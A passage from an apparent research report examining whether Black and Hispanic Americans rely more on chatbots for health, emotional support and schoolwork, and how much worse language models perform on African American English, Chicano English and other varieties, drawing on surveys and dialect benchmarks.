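Differences in insurance coverage explain only part of why Black and Hispanic adults ask chatbots about mental health more often than White adults do. If insurance were the only influence, the uninsured share of Black adults would have to be about 56 percentage points higher than that of White adults to produce the nine-point gap in seeking advice. The actual difference is a few points. Hispanic adults lack insurance much more often than White adults do, but the difference would have to be 44 points to explain their seven-point gap. Age explains some of the rest, since adults under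 30 were more than three times as likely as those over 50 to seek mental health advice from AI.

Even people with insurance may live far from a therapist, face a long wait or doubt that a therapist will understand them. McBain and colleagues suggest that Black youth may use chatbots more often because professionals seem less responsive to their needs or are harder to reach, but neither RAND survey tested this explanation.

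KFF asked users why they had turned to AI for health advice. The most common major reason was speed, which 65% cited. Nineteen percent said they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Since 32% of adults had used AI for health advice, those who cited cost make up about 6% of all adults. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% cited cost and about a quarter cited having no regular provider.

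KFF reported these reasons by age and income but not by race. The closest racial comparison is about social media and comes from KFF's next poll, of 2,480 adults in May. KFF (2026) found that 29% of Hispanic, 23% of Black and 12% of White adults who sought health advice on social media gave the lack of a regular provider as a major reason. Lacking a regular provider could also lead people to use chatbots, but the two groups of users differ. KFF found that poorer adults were especially likely to use social media for health advice, while use of AI varied little with income. Hispanic adults used both more than White adults did.

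Many people use chatbots in addition to professional care. McBain and colleagues found that 28% of young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot, compared with 19% of all young people. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, adults who were seeing a mental health professional had about twice the odds of using AI for support as those who had never seen one. If people turned to chatbots mainly because they lacked access to care, we would expect the opposite of both patterns. People who seek professional help probably have more troubles to discuss, so they discuss them with chatbots too.

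Among the 511 AI users in Ueda and colleagues' survey who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they had gone less often since they started using AI, while 14% said they had gone more often. The share who had gone less often was 31% among Black respondents, 32% among Hispanic respondents and 28% among White respondents. With only 90 Black and 107 Hispanic people in this part of the survey, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The answers also don't show whether the chatbot caused the change. Someone may have stopped seeing a therapist because of cost and then turned to AI.

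In KFF's first poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who had asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional. For most of the second group, the chatbot's answer may have been the last advice they got, though some will have asked about a passing worry that needed no follow-up.

### Accepting the answer

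Accepting a chatbot's answers is the part of reliance that leads most directly to harm, because wrong answers do harm mainly when people act on them. It is also the hardest part to measure in a survey, because people who accept a wrong answer usually don't know it was wrong.

Pew's figures on teenagers are only weak evidence of who relies on chatbots. Among those who used chatbots for schoolwork, about 63% of Black, 52% of Hispanic and 45% of White teenagers found them extremely or very helpful. People who find a tool very helpful may check it less, but the high ratings may also be accurate, if chatbots help most where other help is scarce. About 54% of Black teenagers who used chatbots felt extremely or very confident using them, compared with 38% of Hispanic and 40% of White users. Confident users may be careless, or they may be good at spotting mistakes.

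Experiments can separate these possibilities by giving people answers the researchers know are wrong. Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and much less on the particular answer. If people's habits differ this much, how often a group uses chatbots is a poor guide to how many of its members act on bad answers.

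Lack of time may matter too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people may accept a model's answer without checking it when a task demands more attention than they can spare. Someone who works two jobs and looks after children has little attention to spare at the end of the day. Disadvantage could plausibly lead to overreliance in this way, but the argument is general and doesn't show that this happens more in one racial group than in another.

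One large experiment, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), tested whether speakers of AAE rely more on a model that writes in their own variety. The participants were 498 Black Americans who said they used and understood AAE. Each watched two videos of under a minute, including a well-known one in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a ball game. After each video, they answered ten questions about details that few viewers would notice, such as the color of a woman's watch.

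With each question, participants saw the opening of a simulated chatbot's reply. The replies were in SAE for one video, as in "Of course, I think it's", and in AAE for the other, as in "Fa sho, I feel like it's". The researchers prepared the replies in advance and ended each one before the answer, so participants could judge only how it sounded. Participants then chose to use the chatbot's response or work out the answer themselves. Reliance was the share of questions on which they chose the chatbot.

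Basoah and colleagues expected more reliance on the model that wrote African American English (AAE) than on the one that wrote Standard American English (SAE), but found slightly less. Among the 399 participants who recognized which model used AAE, average reliance was 0.72 for the SAE model and 0.68 for the AAE model, a difference of one acceptance in about 28 questions. The effect size (Cohen's *d*), which expresses the difference as a fraction of the typical spread between people, was 0.12. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. The differences in trust (0.19), satisfaction (0.20) and frustration (0.22) were somewhat larger, all in favor of SAE. When participants had to pick one model, 70% picked the one that wrote SAE.

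Their comments help explain why. Some enjoyed the AAE replies, and one said they "felt more like me talking". Others found them fake or mocking, or disliked the idea of a machine using the variety, especially if its programmers weren't Black. Many thought SAE sounded clearer and more professional. Some of the stock phrases, such as "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", are doubtful AAE, and a real chatbot with a better command of the variety might do better.

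AAE speakers in the experiment did not think less of the chatbot for using SAE, which matters for the argument about harm. Commercial chatbots normally reply in SAE, and when one misreads a question, it will usually give a fluent SAE answer to the wrong question. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the style of such a reply would make AAE speakers doubt it.

The experiment had no comparison group of SAE speakers, so it cannot show whether AAE speakers accept answers more readily than other people. Participants could gain points only by using the chatbot's response when it was right, not by working out the answer themselves. With questions this hard, those rules rewarded gambling on the chatbot, so the 72% should not be taken as a measure of everyday trust. The 399 participants were also unusual, in that about 71% had at least a bachelor's degree and 40% used LLMs daily, compared with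 24% of Black adults in Pew's survey.

### Class and reliance

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and Britain, who placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social and economic standing. People on the top three steps used chatbots more often than people on the bottom three, which suggests that disadvantage does not generally lead to heavier reliance. People on the higher steps were also more likely to use chatbots for work, study and technical tasks such as coding, while those on the lower steps used them more for entertainment and general conversation.

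The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but modest, with a Cramér's V of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The participants were paid online workers, who may use chatbots more than the public does. Bassignana and colleagues did not compare racial groups, so their results don't directly contradict the evidence on Black and Hispanic users. But the results do show that we can't infer that Black and Hispanic people rely more on chatbots from the fact that they are poorer on average.

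The participants also shared 6,482 of their own chatbot requests, which show why frequency of use is an incomplete measure of reliance. Someone from the lower group asked for the best way to reduce a debt, while someone from the upper group asked how long to invest. In requests about jobs, someone from the lower group wanted a cover letter for a restaurant, and someone from the upper group wanted strategies for managing a team. People in the upper group may ask more questions, but a person in debt is less likely to have an accountant who would catch a bad answer.

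Pew found that teenagers in the poorest households were less likely to use chatbots than those in the richest. But among teenagers who used them, about 36% of the poorest group did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, compared with 11% of the richest. Adoption rates alone therefore don't show the heavier reliance on chatbots for schoolwork among poorer users.

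## Whether surveys by race show that dialect speakers rely more

Surveys have found that Black teenagers and adults rely more on chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support, but those surveys did not ask how people speak or write, and no other national survey of chatbot use appears to have. The argument about harm therefore depends on the assumption that most of the Black respondents who rely on chatbots speak African American English (AAE).

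Surveys could easily ask people which dialect they speak. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did so for *Lost in Simulation*, which recruited White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of AAE to try out a customer-service chatbot. They asked volunteers whether their everyday English was mostly SAE, mostly AAE or a mixture. They also asked how often people used AI tools, but did not report the answers by dialect. Those figures would not settle much anyway, because the study kept only White people who chose SAE and Black people who chose AAE, so its data cannot separate dialect from race. It also left out everyone who chose the mixture.

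### What a group average leaves open

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a group average as a fact about particular members of the group. Pew Research Center found that 21% of Black adults had used chatbots for medical advice, and Lin and colleagues repeat a rough estimate that 80% of Black adults speak AAE. These two percentages don't show how many of the Black adults who asked chatbots for medical advice speak AAE.

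If all 21 people who have asked speak AAE, the rate among AAE speakers is 21 out of 80, or about 26%. But if all 20 people who don't speak AAE have asked, only one AAE speaker has, and the rate is about 1%. The survey is consistent with both rates and everything in between, so the rate among AAE speakers could be well above or far below the 18% among White adults.

If *s* is the share of the group that speaks AAE, *a* the rate among AAE speakers and *b* the rate among the rest of the group, the group's rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. The survey measures only the group's rate, so we have to assume something about *b* to find *a*.

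Ford and Ford's data suggest a more realistic limit for *b* than 100%, because the share of adults in households using AI roughly doubles from the lowest incomes to the highest. Black adults who don't speak AAE may be better off on average than those who do, but the two groups are unlikely to differ in income as much as the poorest and richest households. So it is fairly safe to assume that neither group is more than twice as likely as the other to ask for medical advice.

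| Share of Black adults who speak AAE | Possible rate among AAE speakers, with no assumption | Possible rate if neither group's rate is more than double the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12–23% | 19–22% |
| 80% | 1–26% | 18–23% |
| 50% | 0–42% | 14–28% |
| 20% | 0–100% | 12–35% |

These ranges ignore sampling error, which would widen all of them. The lower rows matter because the true share may be well below 80%, and because a chatbot responds to what people type. The share of Black adults who type AAE to chatbots could easily be 20% or less, in which case the survey alone would not rule out any value.

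A stronger assumption, that AAE speakers are at least as likely as other Black adults to ask, narrows the range at 80% to between 21% and 26%. This is plausible if people turn to chatbots because they can't reach a doctor and if AAE speakers have worse access to doctors. But people with higher incomes and more education use AI more, which is evidence against the assumption. KFF found that use of AI for health advice varied little with income, so it is reasonable to guess that AAE speakers and other Black adults ask for medical advice at equal rates.

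A racial gap in chatbot use is stronger evidence that dialect speakers rely more on chatbots when the gap is large. If AAE speakers were no more likely than White adults to have used chatbots for medical advice, about 33% of Black adults who don't speak AAE would have to have done so, which is high but possible. For emotional support, where 15% of Black and 7% of White adults have used chatbots, the same calculation gives 47% of Black adults who don't speak AAE. For doing all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, which 18% of Black and 6% of White teenagers do, it gives 66% of Black teenagers who don't speak AAE.

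For AAE speakers to use chatbots no more than White people do, other Black Americans would need rates of 23% for emotional support and 30% for schoolwork, even if only half of Black Americans speak AAE. Those rates are three to five times the White rates, which is hard to believe, so AAE speakers probably use chatbots more than White people do for these two purposes. These figures don't show whether they write to chatbots in AAE.

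### Hispanic and Asian respondents

The same calculation isn't possible for Hispanic adults, because no single variety of English is associated with them the way AAE is with Black adults. Pew's Hispanic category can include people who write only SAE, people who mix English and Spanish in one sentence, and people who write to ChatGPT entirely in Spanish.

Speakers of Chicano English, Spanglish and Spanish would run into different problems. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Stanford tested speech recognition on Chicano English and Spanglish separately because a system may handle one better than the other (Georgia Tech, 2024). In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people completed a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable, but enjoyed it less and did worse when the chatbot broke the patterns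 of bilingual speech by mixing the languages at random or ungrammatically. Someone who writes only in Spanish faces a gap in performance between languages rather than between dialects.

Pew's Asian respondents, all of them English speakers, include people who grew up speaking SAE, speakers of Indian or Singaporean English, and bilinguals who may prefer to use chatbots in Korean or Tagalog. No published figures seem to show which languages Asian or Hispanic Americans use with chatbots. If most Asian users write SAE, dialect would make chatbots work little or no worse for the group that uses them most.

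### Switching before typing

People who speak African American English (AAE) every day may avoid it when using a machine. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found that AAE speakers often have to adapt their speech in advance for language technology to understand them. Speech recognition drew particular complaints. Typing removes accent as a cause of failure, but differences in grammar and vocabulary remain.

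There is less evidence about typed chatbots. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans about ChatGPT, autocorrect and other writing tools. One of them, a graduate student, described a colleague who was uncomfortable using AAE with ChatGPT because ChatGPT often failed to recognize the dialect, even though "that's how they text". This is a secondhand report about one person. Other participants kept using AAE even though autocorrect kept changing their words, but they were texting friends and family. Ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they had probably practiced writing SAE more than most people.

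Research on chatbot users in general gives some reason to doubt that people switch to careful, formal English when writing to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared messages to an LLM assistant with messages to human agents and found that people wrote to the LLM more briefly, less formally and with simpler grammar. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving ChatGPT to infer it. People who word their messages less carefully may also be less likely to avoid AAE.

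Neither study examined dialect, however, and dialect shows less in short messages. "Toddler cough at night what to do" could come from a speaker of any variety. Habitual *be* can't appear in a message without a verb, so a dialect speaker who uses chatbots heavily but types in fragments may see almost no drop in performance, even without deciding to switch to standard English.

People don't seem to take on much of a chatbot's style during a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that LLMs adapt to their users' style significantly more than users adapt to theirs. If AAE speakers switch to SAE, they probably do so mostly before sending the first message, out of habit or because of earlier failures.

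A better chatbot could make switching less necessary. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), four participants, more than half of the group, said they could communicate effectively with the chatbot despite limited English. They often typed fragments or non-standard grammar, and several were surprised that it understood. This reduced the pressure they felt to write correctly. But the participants judged whether the replies felt relevant and supportive, and a reply can feel relevant even when the chatbot has missed a detail. They also spoke English as an additional language, which is different from speaking AAE.

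### Dialect in chatbot logs

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, searched for AAE in WildChat, a public collection of roughly a million chatbot conversations. They used software to look for features such as *ain't* and negative concord in 162,842 opening messages in English, and it flagged 0.5% of them. A panel checked 13 of the flagged messages and confirmed an AAE feature in only three. Most of the false alarms came from templates for creative writing, code and names. After correcting for these errors, Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of the messages contain an AAE feature (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.25%).

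The true share is probably higher. The software could not reliably detect dropped forms of *to be* or verbs without the third-person *-s*, as in "my sister keep calling", so the estimate leaves out both. Kou and colleagues also excluded messages shorter than 20 words and messages marked as toxic. Basoah and colleagues note that toxicity detectors flag AAE more often than equivalent SAE, so the toxicity filter may have removed some AAE messages.

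A low share doesn't show that AAE speakers are switching, because nobody knows how many of WildChat's users speak AAE. If AAE speakers wrote 3% of the messages, 0.12% overall would mean that about 4% of their messages contained one of the features. If they wrote only 0.5%, the share of their messages with a feature would be 24%. The lower figure is somewhat plausible, because WildChat's users chose to reach a chatbot through an unusual website. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that such collections lean towards technical users.

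Even 4% would not prove that people were switching away from dialect. Habitual *be* appeared in under 3% of turns in the recorded interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues searched, even though the speakers had good reason to relax. To measure switching, researchers would have to compare what the same person writes to a friend and to a chatbot.

### Less exposure, more work

If AAE speakers usually write to chatbots in SAE, the dialect gap affects fewer of their messages than tests suggest. Suppose a model gives seven fewer correct answers per hundred when questions are in AAE. Someone who writes every message in AAE would lose seven correct answers per hundred, while someone who writes one message in ten in AAE would lose about 0.7. A heavy user who always writes in SAE could lose none.

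But switching takes effort that SAE speakers don't have to make. An AAE speaker has to notice which words a chatbot might misread, replace them and check that the meaning hasn't changed. The last step is easy to get wrong. Changing "my chest be hurting" to "my chest is hurting" produces correct SAE but loses the information that the pain keeps coming back, which "my chest keeps hurting" would preserve. A test that scored only the message as sent would find no dialect gap, even though the need to switch had made the answer worse.

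Switching to SAE also takes more effort for some people than for others. People who use SAE all day at work may switch without thinking, while those with less practice have to work harder or keep using AAE and risk worse answers. The effort may also discourage people from asking at all, as it seems to have done with the graduate student's colleague. Surveys would then count them as light users or non-users, and the remaining AAE-speaking users would disproportionately be people who switch easily.

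Both effects can occur in the same person, but researchers shouldn't count both harms in full for the same message. Someone who avoids a wrong answer by switching out of AAE has done extra work, while someone whose AAE is misread gets a bad answer and may spend time asking again. Multiplying a group's total chatbot use by the gap measured on AAE would overstate the number of wrong answers and leave out the work of avoiding them.

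### The study that would settle it

To connect reliance with dialect, researchers would need to record the messages people send, the dialect features in those messages, how often the same people use chatbots, and how good the answers are. The experiment by Seshadri and colleagues comes closest. About 220 Americans wrote their own messages to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI, frequency of AI use and task difficulty.

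Some of the gap could come from differences between the participants other than dialect. The participants worked from instructions in SAE, which they could copy, and Seshadri and colleagues did not report how much AAE the participants typed. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with human users and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone, for reasons such as misunderstanding the task or following only part of it.

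Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected more natural messages by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. A program on each person's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The histories show when people used ChatGPT and what they asked, so researchers don't have to depend on people's memory. But the donors gave only their age and gender, and none were recruited in the United States.

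An American version could ask donors about their race, the languages they use and their everyday English, and keep only those who speak a mixture. It could also borrow a task from Basoah and colleagues, who gave people three minutes to write gossip as if texting their best friend. Comparing that text with the same person's chatbot messages would measure switching directly. People who know AAE would have to check the features by hand, because software produced so many false alarms on WildChat.

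Comparing the donated replies is not enough to judge answer quality, because different people ask different questions. Speakers of both varieties could rewrite a sample of the donated messages so that each request existed in AAE and SAE, as Lin and colleagues' annotators did with test questions. Researchers could then send both versions to current chatbots and have experts grade the answers without seeing which version had produced them. They could also ask donors how often they had reworded a message or given up.

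The study would have to be large. The median user in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample had 60 conversations. If AAE appeared in 4% of an AAE speaker's opening messages, a donor with 60 conversations would supply two or three examples, and 500 such donors would supply about 1,200. Paid donors would also differ from the public, and people who ask chatbots about their most private troubles may be the least willing to share their chat histories.

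The link between race and dialect would support the argument if the donors who used the most AAE with chatbots also used chatbots most often, especially for health or schoolwork, and got worse answers because of their wording. If heavy users who speak AAE wrote to chatbots almost entirely in SAE, researchers would need to look for the harm mainly in the effort of rewording their messages and in the questions they decided not to ask.

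## How much worse chatbots perform on non-standard English

The harm to someone who writes to a chatbot in African American English (AAE) depends on how much worse the chatbot performs in AAE than in Standard American English (SAE). Published estimates of this dialect gap range from no measurable difference to more than 15 fewer correct answers per hundred. They vary with the model, the task and how the researchers obtained their dialect text.

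### Asking the same question in two varieties

Researchers usually measure the gap with paired prompts. They write a question with a known answer in both Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE), send each version to a model separately and compare the scores. *That Ain't Right* (Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) pairs a question about what else besides drought "is pushing the Amazon rainforest towards a tipping point" with "what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest toward a tipping point?" Both versions have the same right answer, so if a model keeps doing better on the SAE versions, the wording is probably the reason. Results from real messages by SAE and AAE speakers would be harder to interpret, because the two groups may ask about different things.

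The difference in scores doesn't show how many answers changed. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right in SAE and 72 right in AAE, it may have lost 11 correct answers and gained none, or lost 20 and gained nine. Some changes are luck, since a model can answer the same question differently on two tries. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, uses only the questions where the outcome changed to estimate how likely luck alone would be to make the losses outnumber the gains by at least that much.

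Researchers can get dialect text in three ways. Speakers can rewrite SAE questions, which gives natural phrasing but is slow and expensive. Software can convert thousands of questions, but it may change their meaning or produce sentences that nobody would write. Researchers can also collect what people have already written or said, which is real usage but rarely comes with an SAE version or a correct answer to grade against.

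### Questions rewritten by AAE speakers

Lin and colleagues built the most careful set of pairs, a benchmark called ReDial. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing tests of programming, math, logic and planning. For the programming questions, they chose rewriters with a background in computer science. The rewriters checked and edited one another's work for naturalness, and people who don't speak AAE checked that no essential information was lost. Between September and December 2024, the researchers gave both versions to 13 models.

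| Model | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Gap | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 points | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 points | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 points | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 points | 19% |
| Average of all 13 | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 points | 17% |

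The last column, calculated from the others, shows why a small gap can still matter. The score of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, fell only 2.6 points, but its wrong answers rose from 131 to 163. The gap was statistically significant for every model except the smallest Llama, which got fewer than half the questions right in SAE, so its score had less room to fall.

GPT-4o's gap is the largest in the table, and it comes mostly from one kind of task. The 240 planning questions ask how long a job will take when some of its steps can happen at the same time. GPT-4o solved 188 of them in SAE and only 75 in AAE, which accounts for 113 of the 141 correct answers it lost overall. On the other 976 questions, its score fell from about 84% to 82%. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its overall gap shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3, largely because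 it solved 66% of the AAE planning questions instead of 31%. An AAE speaker who asked GPT-4o to schedule a complicated job in 2024 was therefore at a far greater disadvantage than the 11.6-point gap suggests, and one who asked for help with a short math problem was at a much smaller one.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the gap. First, several of the source tests have been public since 2021, so the models' training data may include the SAE questions and even their answers. Memorization would help more with the original wording than with a new one. This explanation is less likely for the planning questions, which date from 2024.

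Rewriting a question also changes more than its grammar. Where an SAE question said to "encode the answer", for example, the AAE version said to "wrap it up", which is less precise and which plenty of SAE speakers would also say in a casual message. Lin and colleagues didn't ask SAE speakers to reword the questions casually, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from AAE and how much from informal wording in general. They did add typos to the SAE questions, which lowered the larger models' performance less than AAE did, but typos don't test the effect of informal wording. The distinction matters for explaining the gap, but it matters less to a user who would naturally write "wrap it up", because the answer is wrong either way.

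### Questions converted by software

Using software to convert questions allows much larger tests. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used an LLM to convert 2,850 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects and 1,333 logic puzzles into African American English (AAE). They gave it rules for 11 grammatical features of AAE and left out phonetic spellings such as "dat". AAE speakers rated a sample of its output about 8 out of 10 for realism.

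All seven models the researchers tested did worse in African American English than in standard English on every group of questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities, and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science, technology and math. On the logic puzzles, it fell less, from 63.8% to 62.0%.

Some of the gap may come from errors in converting the questions from SAE to AAE. Zhou and colleagues converted the AAE questions back into SAE and reported that the result was 93.7% equivalent in meaning to the original. If about 6% of the questions changed meaning, they could account for up to six points of the gap. Six points is less than half of GPT-4's drop in social science but more than its drop on the logic puzzles.

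Zhou and colleagues also had each model answer 100 of the questions ten times each. GPT-4 averaged 88% correct in SAE and 76% in AAE, and its answers to the same question differed more often in AAE. A student who repeats a question in AAE is therefore more likely to get a different answer, which might warn her that something is wrong.

The models explained their answers in SAE whichever variety the question was in, but all seven gave explanations that were easier to read when the question was in AAE. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses the length of sentences and words to rate a text from 0 (very hard) to 100 (very easy). GPT-4's explanations scored 40.5 for SAE questions and 48.5 for AAE questions. Explanations for AAE questions also had more positive and social words and fewer words expressing certainty.

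An easier explanation isn't necessarily worse, and many students would prefer one. The formula can't distinguish a clear explanation from a thin one. But an AAE speaker studying for a college exam hasn't asked for a simpler explanation than her classmate gets. If the models leave out technical vocabulary that the exam will use because of how she writes, that puts her at a disadvantage even when the answer is correct.

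### Beyond AAE

Tests on AAE leave out most Hispanic and Asian Americans. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to convert 12 tests into AAE and into Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. Native speakers rated 120 samples, which averaged at least 6 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. The table shows some results for DeepSeek-V3, one of five models tested, when asked to reason step by step.

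| Task | SAE | AAE | Chicano English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 91.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| Grade-school math problems | 90.3% | 84.1% | 77.2% | 87.1% |
| Formal logic | 74.2% | 63.6% | 62.9% | 68.1% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 88.4% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Short programming tasks | 74.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% | 83.0% |

The SAE column gives the scores that the researchers compared with AAE. Those for the other varieties differ by less than half a point.

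The 13-point gap on math problems in Chicano English is part of the limited evidence that Hispanic users' English may also lead to worse answers. But two rows are reason for caution about the whole table. On the pronoun task, where guessing would get about half the answers right, DeepSeek-V3 did little better than guessing in any of the three varieties. These varieties have different grammars, so it would be surprising if each one caused the model to do so badly. More likely, GPT-4o changed the pronouns or the words around them and spoiled many of the questions.

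On the programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3 scored about ten points higher in AAE than in SAE when told to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it scored 85.9% in SAE and 85.3% in AAE. With it, the SAE score fell by almost 12 points while the AAE score barely moved. The gap therefore comes from an odd drop in the SAE score, which something other than dialect must have caused.

Gupta and colleagues also deliberately made their test harder by discarding conversions that closely resembled the original. This removed 16% of the math problems in AAE and 57% of those in Indian English. Assuming DeepSeek-V3 would have done equally well on both versions of the discarded problems, keeping them would have cut the AAE gap from about six points to five and the Indian English gap from about three points to just over one. The published gaps are therefore a better measure of performance on strongly marked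 dialect than on everything a speaker might type.

Some tests had very few problems left in AAE. For another programming test, only 26 of 164 remained. DeepSeek-V3's SAE score in that comparison was 94.1%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 26 can produce. Unless Gupta and colleagues averaged several runs, the SAE and AAE scores can't come from the same questions, so that comparison isn't paired.

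### A test that found no clear gap

Coggins and colleagues found little difference in how well three models answered factual questions in SAE and AAE. They used an online tool to convert the questions into AAE, had an AAE speaker review the converted questions, and graded the models' answers to 100 of them by hand.

| Model | Wrong in SAE | Wrong in AAE | Wrong in West African Pidgin English |
|---|---|---|---|
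| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| Grok 2 | 56 | 55 | 69 |

None of the differences for AAE was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a gap as large as the one Lin and colleagues found. Even Gemini's eight extra errors in West African Pidgin English were not significant, so an average AAE gap of 6.8 points would not have been either. The models also got about half the questions wrong in SAE, partly because the researchers had removed the passages that contained the answers and some of the reference answers were out of date. That left fewer correct answers that a change of wording could turn into errors.

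The result still suggests that someone looking up a fact in AAE probably faces a smaller gap than someone who needs several conditions taken into account. The AAE version of the question about the Amazon keeps "drought", "Amazon rainforest" and "tipping point", the words that matter most. A planning problem depends on every clause, so misreading one can make the whole answer wrong.

GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 did make significantly more errors in West African Pidgin English than in SAE. Pidgin differs from SAE in more of its vocabulary and spelling than AAE does. One model mistook the interjection "Chai" for a scientist's name in a question about NASA. People who type in Pidgin may therefore face a larger performance gap than people who type in AAE.

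### Replies to real writing

Accuracy tests don't measure how a reply comes across to the reader. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had GPT-3.5 reply to real informal writing, including letters, text messages and social media posts, in ten varieties of English. It replied to about 50 messages in each variety, and native speakers of that variety rated the replies on five-point scales.

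Raters scored replies to the other eight varieties worse, on average, than replies to SAE and Standard British English: 9% worse for comprehension, 15% for condescension, 19% for stereotyping and 25% for demeaning content. These percentages are differences in average ratings, not shares of replies. A rise from 1.6 to 2.0 on a five-point scale would count as 25%, and most raters could still consider the replies inoffensive.

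AAE was a partial exception. Raters found replies to it no more stereotyping than replies to the two standard varieties, and among the least demeaning for the eight non-standard ones. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that OpenAI might have worked on AAE in particular, though they had no evidence of it. Replies to AAE did get worse ratings for condescension and naturalness. Raters found the replies to Indian and Jamaican English the most demeaning, though most American research on dialect concentrates on AAE.

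Because the messages were real, the AAE and Indian English ones had no SAE versions. The SAE messages came from Reddit, the AAE messages from Twitter and the Indian English messages from personal letters. Different people also rated each variety. Some of the differences may therefore reflect what the messages were about, or how strict the raters were, rather than dialect.

GPT-3.5's replies kept 78% of the distinctive features in Standard American English (SAE) messages but only 3% of those in African American English (AAE) messages. This may not be a disservice, since the AAE speakers in the experiment by Basoah and colleagues mostly preferred a chatbot that wrote SAE. Trying to match the user's style also had drawbacks. When the Berkeley researchers told the models to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but were rated 18% higher for stereotyping.

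Tone probably matters most when people want emotional support, and Black adults seem to rely on chatbots for this more than White adults do. A condescending reply to a math question can still contain the right answer, but someone who has just described a bad week may stop talking if the reply is condescending. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that dialect can also change how often a model declines to answer.

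### How typical the test questions are

Most of these tests use more concentrated AAE than people produce in conversation. Over a third of the recorded interview excerpts that De Timmerman and colleagues searched contained none of five marked features. At least 394 of the 500 single turns had none, because the counts of turns containing each feature add up to only 106. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues instructed their converter to apply rules for 11 features to each question, and Gupta and colleagues discarded the questions that had changed least.

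When Lin and colleagues used software to insert AAE features into SAE questions, models generally did worse as the number of features increased. The drop in performance for a message with a single *ain't* is therefore probably smaller than the tests suggest.

Counting grammatical features can also make ordinary messages look more standard than they are. In the same experiment, models did worse on the speakers' own rewriting than on text with even the most inserted features. Words and phrases not on any list of AAE grammar, such as certain uses of *up*, predicted GPT-4o's failures slightly better than 12 well-documented features did. An excerpt with none of De Timmerman and colleagues' five features may still contain wording that a model handles badly.

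De Timmerman and colleagues argue that researchers should test models on real conversation, because tweets and song lyrics are often performances and synthetic text can reproduce stereotypes. In their own study, they asked models to identify the five features in interviews and to continue the conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, detected almost all of the features but also reported some that weren't there. Using real conversation makes a gap much harder to measure, however. The interviews have no SAE version and a conversation has no right answer, so neither task shows whether an AAE speaker would get worse help.

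It is hard to settle on one number because the kinds of evidence have opposite weaknesses. The average drop of about seven points that Lin and colleagues found is the best estimate for 2024 models answering questions in marked AAE. The average drop across all of an AAE speaker's messages was probably smaller.

### Writing in dialect and stating one's race

A chatbot might also respond differently to people because of their race, whatever variety of English they write. Researchers test for this by keeping a request the same and changing only the apparent identity of the person asking.

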